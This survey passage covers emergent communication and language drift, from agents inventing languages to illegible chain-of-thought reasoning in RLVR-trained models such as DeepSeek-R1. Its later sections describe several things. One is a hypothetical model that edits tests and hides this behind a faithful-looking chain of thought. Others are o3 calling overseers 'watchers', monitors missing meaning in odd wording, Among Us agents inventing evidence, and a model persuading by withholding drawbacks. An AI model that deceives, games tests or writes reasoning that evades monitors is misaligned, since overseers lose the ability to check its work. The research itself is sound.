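The best case for having agents invent a language before they learn a human one comes from languages with very little text. In *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020) trained two pairs of agents on photographs without captions. Each pair invented a language in which the listener could pick the right photograph out of 128 more than 99% of the time. The researchers then joined the listener from one pair to the speaker from the other to make a translator, and trained it on a small number of translated sentences.

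With 500 sentence pairs, this translator scored 8.44 BLEU from English to German, compared with 4.28 for the same kind of network with random starting weights. With 29,000 pairs, it scored 25.92, compared with 20.36. There were also gains for Czech, Romanian and French. Practice at communicating can therefore give a network a useful start, even though the practice teaches it no words of any human language.

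The invented language accounted for only part of this improvement. With 500 sentence pairs, the invented-language weights alone raised the German score from 4.28 to 6.48. The rest came from adding a small layer between the two halves of the translator and from penalizing movement away from the weights learned in the game, with the penalty weakening over time. With the penalty but without the added layer, the translator scored slightly below the network that started from random weights. When the researchers trained only the added layer and kept the other weights fixed after the game, the score was zero.

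In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) transferred the agents' messages rather than the agents themselves. They pretrained a language model on messages that agents had invented about photographs, then trained it on 2 million words or word pieces from each of ten human languages. Pretraining on 2 million invented symbols lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6% compared with no pretraining.

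At that size, the invented text was even better preparation than the same amount of Spanish from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues suggest it was easier to learn from because it was simpler and more repetitive. But increasing the text to 30 million symbols reduced perplexity by only another 2.4% with the invented language, compared with 23.8% with Spanish.

Much of the benefit also had little to do with sentence structure. For Romanian, pretraining on the invented text lowered perplexity from 265 to 198. Pretraining on the same text with the symbols shuffled within each message lowered it to 211, which is about four fifths of the improvement. Pretraining on messages from an untrained speaker raised perplexity to 313, so the game had produced some useful regularity, though perhaps mostly in which symbols occur together.

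Yao and colleagues used picture captions to compare invented and human language more directly. They first trained a network to produce either invented messages or English captions for 2.8 million pictures, then trained it on a set of human captions for other pictures.

| Human captions for the final training | No pretraining (BLEU) | Invented messages first (BLEU) | English captions first (BLEU) |
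|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| 50,000 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| About 500,000 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

Pretraining on invented messages helped most when human captions were scarce, but pretraining on English captions helped considerably more in that case. With the full set of human captions, neither kind of pretraining made much difference.

These experiments address a different question from Lowe and colleagues, so they do not contradict that work. They show that pretraining on an invented language can be better than no pretraining for a network that will afterwards learn only from human data. The invented language does not need to be preserved, and the final network does not return to self-play, so it has no opportunity to drift away from human language.

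After pretraining on human language, a communication game can also help with languages that have little training text. Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, started with mBART, a model trained on text in 25 languages. They trained it to describe pictures in English, then to play a picture game in two languages with a KL penalty, and then to translate by a method that needs no human translations. When the speaker worked from English captions, the average score for translation between English and Nepali rose from 3.60 to 4.14 BLEU. Scores for Chinese, German and Sinhala rose by 5% or less. When the speaker had only the picture, the Sinhala score fell from 2.95 to 0.04. The baseline had not received the extra training on English captions, so the game may not account for the whole gain.

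### What would settle the question

For agents that have to talk to people, the evidence favours using human data from the start. But Lowe and colleagues studied single messages and small networks, without general pretraining on large collections of text. Their ideal test also put starting with invented languages at a disadvantage, because the student copied the 50 languages instead of learning how to acquire a new one. A fairer experiment would give the strongest version of each approach the same human data and computing time. One group of agents would start with the human data and keep returning to it during self-play. The other would first practise on many invented languages through meta-learning, then train on the human data with the same mixture of updates. The researchers would vary the amount of human data, repeat each run many times, and test both groups in conversations with people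 they had not trained with.

The experiment would also need other kinds of pretraining for comparison. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) calls for rigorous comparisons with text from other human languages and with ordinary synthetic data, which takes fewer resources to produce than an invented language. One such kind of synthetic data is nested brackets, which have structure but no meaning or speakers. In the language-modelling test by Yao and colleagues, invented text usually did as well as brackets or better, but brackets did better for Basque and Finnish with more than 15 million symbols.

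Later results from pretraining on synthetic data are mixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that it tends to make some abilities of language models appear earlier, but not pattern completion, and that firm conclusions need a larger sample. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers several human languages, finds that it doesn't always help. If brackets worked as well as invented messages in the full experiment, the benefit would come from practice with structured sequences, and agents wouldn't need to communicate before learning a human language.

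## Do people understand the fine-tuned agents and gain from them?

Designers keep agents in English so that people can use them, but experiments with people don't all test the same thing. Dialogue is readable if a person can follow it. Judges assessed this by ranking the community-trained agents' dialogues for grammar and relevance. Dialogue is usable if a person can do the task from it. Das and colleagues tested this by having participants look for a picture after reading a finished transcript. Having people pick a picture from a reranker's caption also tested it. An agent is helpful if a person does better talking to it than to an alternative, such as the same agent before fine-tuning.

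An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the fine-tuned answerer incorrectly said that a skateboarder was wearing a helmet. The answer was readable but misleading.

### People ask and the agent answers

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the visual dialogue answerer is helpful to people. In its game, GuessWhich, a person takes the questioner's role and starts from a caption written by a program. The person asks nine questions and, after each answer, picks the most likely picture from a pool of similar ones. After the last round, the person clicks on pictures until they find the right one, and the number of guesses is the score.

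Twenty-eight people played ten games each with the answerer that had only imitated people, and 28 played ten each with the answerer fine-tuned on reward. The researchers also had bots play as questioners. The table gives the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | With the imitating answerer | With the fine-tuned answerer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitating bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
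| Fine-tuned bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Fine-tuning both bots saved 0.9 guesses, but people did no better with the fine-tuned answerer. They scored slightly worse with it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). They also rated the two answerers about equally for accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency and understanding of the picture and the questions.

Most of the bots' gain could not have carried over to people, though, because it came from the questioner. Replacing only the imitating answerer with the fine-tuned one saved 0.3 guesses when the questioner was the imitating bot and none when it was the fine-tuned bot. In GuessWhich a person replaced the questioner, leaving only the fine-tuned answerer, which had improved less. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from about 0.4 guesses saved to 1.1 lost, so a gain of 0.9 for people is unlikely, but a gain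 of 0.3 could have gone unnoticed.

The division of labour also explains why Das and colleagues' participants could find pictures more easily from the fine-tuned transcripts. They read questions that the fine-tuned questioner had adapted to its partner. The GuessWhich players asked their own questions, which were mostly yes-or-no questions, with questions about colour the next most common. Some players just typed a noun such as "people". The answerer was often wrong, and in a few games a single false answer led the player to pursue the wrong picture.

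### The agent asks and people answer

Chattopadhyay and colleagues left the reverse test, in which a bot questions a person, for later work. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues ran such a test with a new questioner in *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020). They wanted an agent that could move to a new game without anyone recording new human conversations.

Their questioner learns English from VQAv2, a collection of single questions about pictures. Each question comes with two similar pictures that have different answers, so it works as a guessing game with one round. The questioner then practises games with up to nine pictures and nine rounds, some of them with pictures of animals or birds. It can see all the pictures, and its only feedback is whether it picks the right one. The games have no captions because Mironenco and colleagues had found that a caption leaves the dialogue little to add.

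The design resembles Zhao and colleagues' latent actions. A planner chooses a code of 128 symbols, each with four possible values, and a speaker turns the code into a question. The speaker's weights stay fixed when the agent moves to the new game. Cogswell and colleagues compared this agent with its pretrained version and with a more common design, in which the code is a list of continuous numbers and the speaker keeps learning.

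| Questioner | Right picture with a bot answering, nine everyday photographs | Right picture with a bot answering, nine bird photographs | Right picture with a person answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 18% | 36% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned, speaker included | 78% | 38% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned, speaker frozen | 53% | 74% | 69% |

On everyday photographs, the agent with the trainable speaker was easily the best partner for a bot, but it fell well behind with people. Its questions had moved far from ordinary English, with a perplexity of 40.7 under a language model of human questions, compared with 2.6 for the frozen speaker's. The games with people were shorter, with four questions each, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. The percentages in the last column match 34 of 49, 22 of 49 and 11 of 48 games, which suggests a small sample, but the 12-game gap between the top two is unlikely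 to be chance.

Cogswell and colleagues also showed workers pairs of questions and asked which was more understandable. Workers chose the frozen speaker's question 49.4% of the time and the trainable speaker's 17.9%, and otherwise called them equal. When asked which was more relevant to the pictures, they chose the frozen speaker's 47.8% of the time and the trainable speaker's 30.2%. Workers rated the pretrained questioner about equal to the frozen speaker, the best agent, on both measures, yet it found the right picture only 23% of the time. That is no better than guessing if the pools held four pictures, as they did in the rating study.

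People gained from fine-tuning here, though probably not because the agent learned to ask much better questions. When a bot answered the questions, fine-tuning raised average accuracy across ten kinds of game from 72% to 81%. A version that kept asking the pretrained model's questions and only learned to make better use of the answers reached 78%. Freezing the speaker also had less effect than one might expect, since with a trainable speaker and nearly everything else the same, accuracy was 82% and the questions were only somewhat harder to understand. The most important protection for the English was a term in the pretraining objective that limits how much information the code can carry.

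Stefan Lee and Dhruv Batra, who were among Das's 2017 co-authors, also worked on this paper. It says the original visual dialogue agents' language diverged until people found it difficult to understand, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that those agents stayed in English.

### Bad partners without any language

A person can understand every word an agent uses and still find it a poor partner, because the agent acts as if people behave like the bots it trained with. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and can't send each other messages. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

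Self-play produces strong players of Go, but it may not produce good cooks, because cooking together is cooperative and a partner's mistake hurts both players. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help. In one of Carroll and colleagues' small examples, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative example, an agent aims for a shared 8 points, assuming its partner will choose well too, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

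The cooking agents trained in self-play relied on many such assumptions. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone walked clockwise for some parts of the job and anticlockwise for others. People didn't follow this rule, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

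Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate them, and used it as the partner for a new agent. The new agent began in self-play and switched gradually to the imitated human, because agents trained with a competent partner from the start let that partner do all the work. Training with the imitated human could come after self-play because the task involved no language that self-play could distort.

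Sixty people then each played five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with an imitated human scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best other agent in the remaining two. Across all five, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than agents that had trained in a small population of bots (p < 0.01). These results exclude games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent is not quite significant (p = 0.06).

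The differences were smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, they worked out which route the self-play agent kept taking and stayed off it. That raises the team's score without the agent adapting to the person.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitated human had helped merely by being unpredictable, which exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety helps a good deal. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in the ring-shaped kitchen, one agent trained on deliberately varied conventions beat the average score of 3.25 for a person teamed with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared six training methods with 73 people and supports varying the kitchens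 as well as the partners.

However, the variety among training partners has to include what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so a population trained on reward may include agents that make it in many different ways but none that want tomatoes. An agent trained with that population then spoils the person's soup.

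A dialogue agent can learn from human captions and conversations what "the top pot" means, but not which pot its partner is going to use.

### Shorthand between partners

People depart from ordinary usage when they talk to the same partner repeatedly, so departures from human data may not always be the faults they have seemed so far. You might tell a visitor to meet you on the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building, and the next time just say "on the patio". Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* to explain what they want from a language model. Existing models tend to repeat the full description however often they have given it.

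Their experiment uses a repeated referential game. A speaker and a listener both have the same four pictures, and the speaker describes each of them five times over 20 rounds. After every round, both know whether the listener chose correctly. To train the speaker, a pretrained model with 12 billion weights called Gemma 3, the researchers simulated games with another model as the listener:

1. The speaker writes four descriptions of the target.
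2. The listener guesses a picture from each.
3. The shortest description that led to the right picture becomes the preferred one.
4. Training makes the speaker more likely to write it, relative to descriptions that were longer or that failed.

The listener's weights stay fixed while the speaker learns, and a KL term keeps the speaker close to the pretrained model. The training data contain no examples of people developing shorthand, whereas *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) collects such examples from the scripts of television series.

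Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with 65 people on photographs and 60 on tangrams, abstract figures that have no standard names. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In the last round, people also responded faster to this speaker than to any of the other models. After a while, the speaker left "with triangle tail" out of its description of one tangram, and people still found the right figure.

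Both parts of the training signal, success and brevity, were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate with people than the main model, but over a game with photographs its messages grew 7% longer and its accuracy didn't improve. With a speaker trained only to be brief, a simulated listener performed close to chance. The main model's advantage was therefore saving people effort, though it was somewhat less accurate. With photographs, people didn't clearly prefer it to the alternatives.

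A score that measures distance from a dataset would count this shorthand as drift, but the person was there when it developed. The model reused words it had already explained in longer descriptions, whereas two bots that come to use "punk" for a child do so before any person joins them. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so the next person gets full descriptions again.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) also separates this work from language drift. It argues that the training used in this work can't produce arbitrary changes because it aims at efficient communication with people. That seems too strong, since the listener during training was a model and might have accepted a description that would confuse a person. The fixed listener and the KL term make this less likely, but the games with people are better evidence that people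 understand the agents than the aim of the training is.

Human speakers aren't a uniform standard either. Of the 30 people who described photographs for others, 21 settled on consistent wording. The other nine kept varying theirs, and listeners took longer to respond to them. A short message can also succeed by leaving out something the listener would want to know. Vaduguru and colleagues mention a model that quickly persuades someone to buy a product by withholding its drawbacks.

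### What a sound test would measure

A sound test would have people who have never interacted with the agent play both roles. Each person would play with either the pretrained or the fine-tuned version, and the trained bot partner would play the same games for comparison.

Researchers should score the first round with a new partner separately. The two have no shared history, so if the person misunderstands a message, it can't be because of shorthand they developed together. Later rounds would show whether they improve with practice. Researchers could bring in a new person halfway through a conversation to test how much any improvement depends on shared history.

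Studies should report effort as well as task success, such as the time people take or the number of words they have to read. They should also measure success over every game that people start. In GuessWhich, 23.3% of those who began the ten games didn't finish, and the analysis left them out. If people give up more often with one agent than with another, the results should include that difference.

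A person may also misunderstand the agent's message and pick the right picture for the wrong reason. Before revealing the answer, researchers could ask the person what the message meant and compare the reply with the picture. To test the agent's understanding, they could swap "yes" and "no" in the person's answers, as in the experiment by Mironenco and colleagues.

Finally, the researchers would repeat all this at several points during fine-tuning. Chattopadhyay et al. and Cogswell et al. compared agents only before and after fine-tuning, which can't show whether people's results rose and then fell as the bots kept improving. Tracking people's results throughout would let a designer know when to stop training.

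## Do large language models stay readable, and at what cost?

Most of the agents described so far learned English from a few collections of captions or conversations. Large language models learn from a vast range of human text, so their English may degrade less during reinforcement learning. But developers now train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward again depends only on the result. The model writes a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, and then gives an answer. A program checks only the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem.

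Let $\pi(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the chain of thought $z$ for question $x$, and $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ the probability that it then gives the right answer $y^*$. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

This is the formula for the signalling game with the chain of thought as the message, so many different codes can again earn the same reward. The speaker and listener are now a single network, so a word can take on a new use without a separate partner having to adapt. For example, an update that makes the model write "punk" for a child can also change what the model does after writing "punk".

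In the signalling game, the listener has only the message, but a language model that writes a chain of thought still has the question when it answers. It may therefore get the answer right whatever it has written, so strange text in the chain of thought could be a code the model uses or noise it ignores.

### Unreadable and unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought can be unreadable, meaning that a person can't follow the wording. It can also be clearly worded but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program but instead edits the test so that the faulty program passes. A chain of thought that describes a careful repair would be readable but unfaithful, while one that mentions the edit in a jumble of English and Chinese would be faithful but hard to read.

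Language drift affects how clearly a chain of thought is worded, not whether it includes the relevant facts. Developers care about both because many of them monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Fixing one problem may not fix the other.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports on R1-Zero, a model trained almost exactly as the signalling-game formula describes. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model for right answers and for putting markers around its reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning also became harder to read, and some chains of thought mixed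 English and Chinese.

The developers did use a KL penalty relative to a reference model, but with a weight of only 0.001. By the threshold formula given earlier, a text that the reference model finds a million times less likely than its English equivalent would cost about 0.001 × 13.8 = 0.014 points. If a right answer earns 1 point, a gain in accuracy of one and a half percentage points would pay for it. (The training algorithm rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide.)

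Every 400 steps, the developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore kept the model close to recent versions of itself rather than to the pretrained model, so small changes in its language could accumulate.

### The price of a reward for one language

For the next model, R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained the model to imitate them. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

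$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}.$$

A chain of thought with 150 English words out of 200 would earn 0.75.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, trained with and without the reward for consistent language. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The mathematics score was about the same either way, but the coding score was slightly lower with the reward. The paper describes this slight loss as worth accepting because people prefer readable text.

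This is one of the few direct measurements of how much performance a language model loses by staying readable. It covers two benchmarks and a model about a hundredth the size of R1, so the loss for R1 could be different.

The reward also measures only part of readability. "Kite kite red beach beach" would earn the maximum, and a clear Chinese sentence would lose points even if the reader knows Chinese. R1 kept writing unreadable passages despite the reward.

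### How common unreadable reasoning is

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought, and four were not. Another language model graded the text in chunks of about 5,000 characters.

R1, R1-Zero and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, QwQ and Qwen3, all produced some unreadable reasoning, but the six Claude models, made by Anthropic, did not. When R1 had to work out how many products a chemical reaction could have, it began in ordinary English, later wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts", and then gave its answer. The models always returned to clear language in the answer meant for the user, so someone who read only the answer would not notice the problem.

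Reinforcement learning probably caused the unreadable reasoning, because DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 and R1-Zero were trained from, almost never wrote this way. Chains of thought also became less readable towards the end and on harder questions. The effect of model size is less clear. The paper's abstract reports more unreadable reasoning in larger models trained the same way, but Jose elsewhere describes size and legibility as mostly uncorrelated.

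### Whether models use the unreadable parts

To test whether the strange text affects QwQ's answers, Jose cut off the model's chains of thought where they became unreadable and made it answer from the legible part alone. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose also reports a 36% increase in wrong answers, which matches the first figure if accuracy dropped by 36 percentage points, from about 68% to about 32%.

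The drop shows that something in the missing text helped the model, but not that the gibberish did. The cut removed everything after that point, including any readable steps, and most models would do worse if made to answer halfway through their reasoning. A fairer comparison would cut readable chains of thought at the same points. Continuing from an edited text may also lower accuracy slightly by itself.

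A second test gives better evidence about whether the unreadable text is a better way to reason. Jose had QwQ answer every question 100 times and compared the legibility of each chain of thought with whether the attempt succeeded. Comparing attempts at the same question keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the result. If the model had developed a more powerful private code, its unreadable attempts should have succeeded more often. The correlation between legibility and success was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged only 0.061.

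Jose considers three explanations:

- The strange words are an accident of unstable training and have no use.
- They are a code that holds information in compressed or hidden form.
- They are vestigial. They contain no reasoning, but the model has come to depend on them as cues for its next step.

Jose favours the last explanation. RLVR rewards every word in a successful attempt, whether or not it contributed, so a useless phrase that often comes before a good step can become a habit. If that is right, models could do the same reasoning in plain language, and training them to do so should barely reduce their performance. The legible reasoning of Claude models supports this, though Jose cautions that they gained less from their chains of thought than the other models did and may have had less RLVR training.

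Context can also make odd wording easier to interpret. In tests, OpenAI's o3 used "watchers" in several chains of thought to mean human overseers. A monitor that knew this could flag a passage that otherwise looked meaningless. But many of the words around "watchers" had no evident meaning, and a monitor can't always tell which ones matter.

### Producing gibberish on purpose

Researchers in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried to create unreadable reasoning so they could study it. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to imitate R1.

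The most effective method was to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At temperature $T$, a program raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 1.5$, a word that was 1,000 times less likely than the top word becomes only $1000^{1/1.5} = 100$ times less likely.

At this temperature, and with an entropy bonus, several runs on school mathematics problems began to produce odd words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" in the middle of solutions. Accuracy stayed level or rose. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the odd words rarely appeared. On a larger and harder set of problems, they appeared even without the bonus and continued after the researchers returned the temperature to 1.

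The steps between the odd words remained complete and readable, so the model had apparently learned to work around the noise. This fits Jose's first explanation better than the other two, at least in small models. R1's developers had encountered a related problem. Higher temperatures made the text incoherent, so they lowered the temperature to 0.7 in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

The SPAR researchers also reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from its starting point. Many models still solved the problem in clear steps rather than in a private language, then printed punctuation marks, in one case hundreds of them. This was the easiest way to earn the extra reward without spoiling the answer. At a temperature of 0.3, some models stayed fully readable despite the reward for divergence.

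A KL divergence can therefore be large even when the reasoning is clear. A designer who uses it to measure drift would have to check where in the text the divergence occurs.

Finally, they tried to make the model compress its reasoning by rewarding it for staying close to a word budget. When the budget was very tight, the model mostly stopped reasoning and guessed. A more gradual version shortened responses to about 180 words or pieces of words, and the remaining reasoning was generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Rewarding brevity did not produce the useful shorthand that Vaduguru and colleagues obtained in their picture game, where the reward also depended on a listener's success.

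### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller suggest that whether a model drifts depends on whether it could already solve the task after pretraining. If it could, RLVR only has to make its successful behaviour more frequent. Otherwise, the model has to learn new behaviour, and it may start to write differently as a result.

They tested this with three small pretrained models, Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion weights each and Qwen with 1.5 billion, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with human solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised learning on the solutions, for 30 runs in all.

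To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought to ten lengths, from empty to nine tenths of the text. Three other small language models then guessed the final answer from each version without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. A chain of thought was considered more legible if the other models could guess the answer from a shorter version.

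| Model | Right answers before training | After RLVR | After supervised learning | Legibility of RLVR text compared with supervised text | Same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The legibility figures are areas between two curves, so they show the direction and relative size of the gap rather than a percentage of answers. A negative figure means the readers followed the RLVR text less well.

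The first column includes answers that would not have earned a reward. Before training, the models often answered the question, then invented further questions and answered those too. The program scored only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, and in another 41% of cases it gave the right answer first but kept writing. About two thirds of its improvement could therefore have come from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma gave few right answers before training and had to learn more.

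The pattern fits the explanation, but novelty is not the only difference between the models. Qwen comes from another company and had different training data. A stronger test would give one model a series of tasks, from familiar to unfamiliar, and measure how its wording changes.

The score also depends on when the answer becomes predictable, which is not quite the same as how clear the text is. On a problem about a dog groomer's discount, a model trained on human solutions went straight to the calculation, while the model trained by RLVR first stated the cost twice. Readers would have waited longer for a clue to the answer, but they could easily have followed every sentence. In another problem, the RLVR model wrote "2 − 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25, which is odd but understandable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing these small models wrote was as unreadable as some of the reasoning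 from leading models.

They also tested whether the models used their chains of thought. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from a different question made the model's original answer much less likely. The text in this experiment therefore had some effect on the answer, unlike the stray words in the SPAR experiments.

Another test used models from other runs of the same method as the readers. Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR understood one another less well than those trained on human solutions did, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, much as chance leads different pairs of agents to different codes. The RLVR models were also worse at mathematics, which would make them worse readers, but the gap remained when models of similar accuracy were compared. In the SPAR experiments, by contrast,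 many of the same odd words appeared in separate runs, so drift is not always unique to a run. If it often is, a developer can't assume that a model from another run can monitor the reasoning.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller also make a mathematical case that readable reasoning must cost reward. Let $P(z, y \mid x)$ be the probability that human text continues question $x$ with reasoning $z$ and answer $y$. They define a model's drift as

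$$D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction to the KL penalty. It grows when the model stops producing things that people would write. They prove three results:

1. RLVR sets no upper limit on drift, even if the model's reward never falls below its starting value.
2. Supervised learning does set a limit, as long as the model fits its examples at least as well as it did at the start.
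3. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The first proof constructs a model that gives the right answer after the least human-like reasoning. Since the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, nothing rules this model out. The result is sound, and it extends the point about the signalling game to language models. However, the drift measure is a poor guide to readability. A model that always wrote the single most likely human solution would also have infinite drift, because it would never write any of the others.

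The second result guarantees a finite limit, but that limit may be large. Sullivan and Koller note that the result concerns the worst case, so a given supervised run may drift further than a given RLVR run.

### Does the third theorem show that readability costs reward?

Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to mean that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. But their measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning. It splits into two parts:

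$$D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big)}_{\text{reasoning}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)}_{\text{answer}}\Big].$$

Suppose human text gives the right answer half the time, whatever the reasoning, and a wrong one otherwise. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do, so the first part is zero. If it gives the right answer with probability 0.99, its drift is

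$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61$$

nats, the unit of a natural logarithm. If the probability rises to 0.999, the drift rises to 2.76. It has no upper limit as the probability approaches 1, and yet not one word of the reasoning has changed.

The proof of the theorem relies on this effect. Human text contains some wrong answers, which a model with the highest possible reward never gives, and that alone makes the drift infinite. Limiting this kind of drift limits reward because it forces the model to keep making some of people's mistakes.

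If the measure covered only the reasoning, the theorem would be false in its general form, because a model that reasoned exactly as people write and then always answered correctly would have no drift and full reward. A real network may not be able to do this, since it may need its written steps to find the answer, and human-like steps may not be enough on the hardest problems. Keeping the reasoning readable would then reduce accuracy, but whether this happens depends on the network and the task, which the theorem does not address.

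Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their experiments don't test the third theorem, and they plan to add some that do. They also argue that developers most need RLVR for new tasks, where there are too few human solutions to imitate, and that drift occurs on these same tasks. This is a reason to expect strange wording to become more common as models improve, but it doesn't show that a model trained to keep its wording plain would solve fewer problems.

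The evidence so far suggests that keeping a model's language readable reduces its performance slightly or not at all. R1's language reward left one of two scores about the same, and QwQ's unreadable attempts were no more successful than its readable ones. In the translation game of Lee and colleagues, the constraints that preserved the agents' English also improved their German.

### Language models that train by talking to each other

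A chain of thought has no outside reader during training, but when language models learn by talking to each other, another model reads their messages and may be learning too. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to play a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it in free text and vote to eject a suspect.

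The researchers trained the model without recordings of people playing. Winning is a weak signal for learning to talk, since a team can win after a useless discussion, so they added two more signals. Each crewmate learned to predict the imposter from the game and the discussion. A speaker also received a reward equal to the change in the total probability that the other crewmates gave the true imposter. If three listeners gave the true imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the total rose from 0.8 to 1.5 and the speaker received 0.7.

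Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained only on the game's rewards. Sarkar and colleagues had to adapt three of the remedies from the smaller experiments to keep the crewmates' messages in English.

The models were trained with a KL penalty, which required careful tuning. When it was too weak, they produced random symbols in discussions after only a few rounds of training, and their performance in the game also stopped improving.

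They also kept one crewmate's weights fixed. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking, so that only the imposter spoke and everyone voted for the speaker. This worked almost perfectly at first, but it would have failed if a person had joined the team and said hello. Silence is an extreme form of private convention, and measures of grammar wouldn't detect it. The convention was useless with the fixed crewmate on the team, because that crewmate couldn't learn it.

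Finally, the models kept learning to predict what the game would show them next. Because the game describes its rooms and players in English, this gave the models supervised training on language without human conversations. It stopped them from using the symbols for game moves in the middle of discussions.

The resulting messages were readable, and many named a suspect and gave a reason, but they were not always true. Crewmates sometimes invented evidence to persuade the others to vote for the right player, because the reward measured whether a message moved beliefs towards the truth, not whether the message itself was true. All the reported win rates come from games between models, so they don't show how well people would understand or trust these crewmates.

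### Stronger models and weaker readers

A chain of thought can also be hard to follow because it leaves out steps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They then gave two small models longer and longer openings of each chain, and the small models tried to finish the problem.

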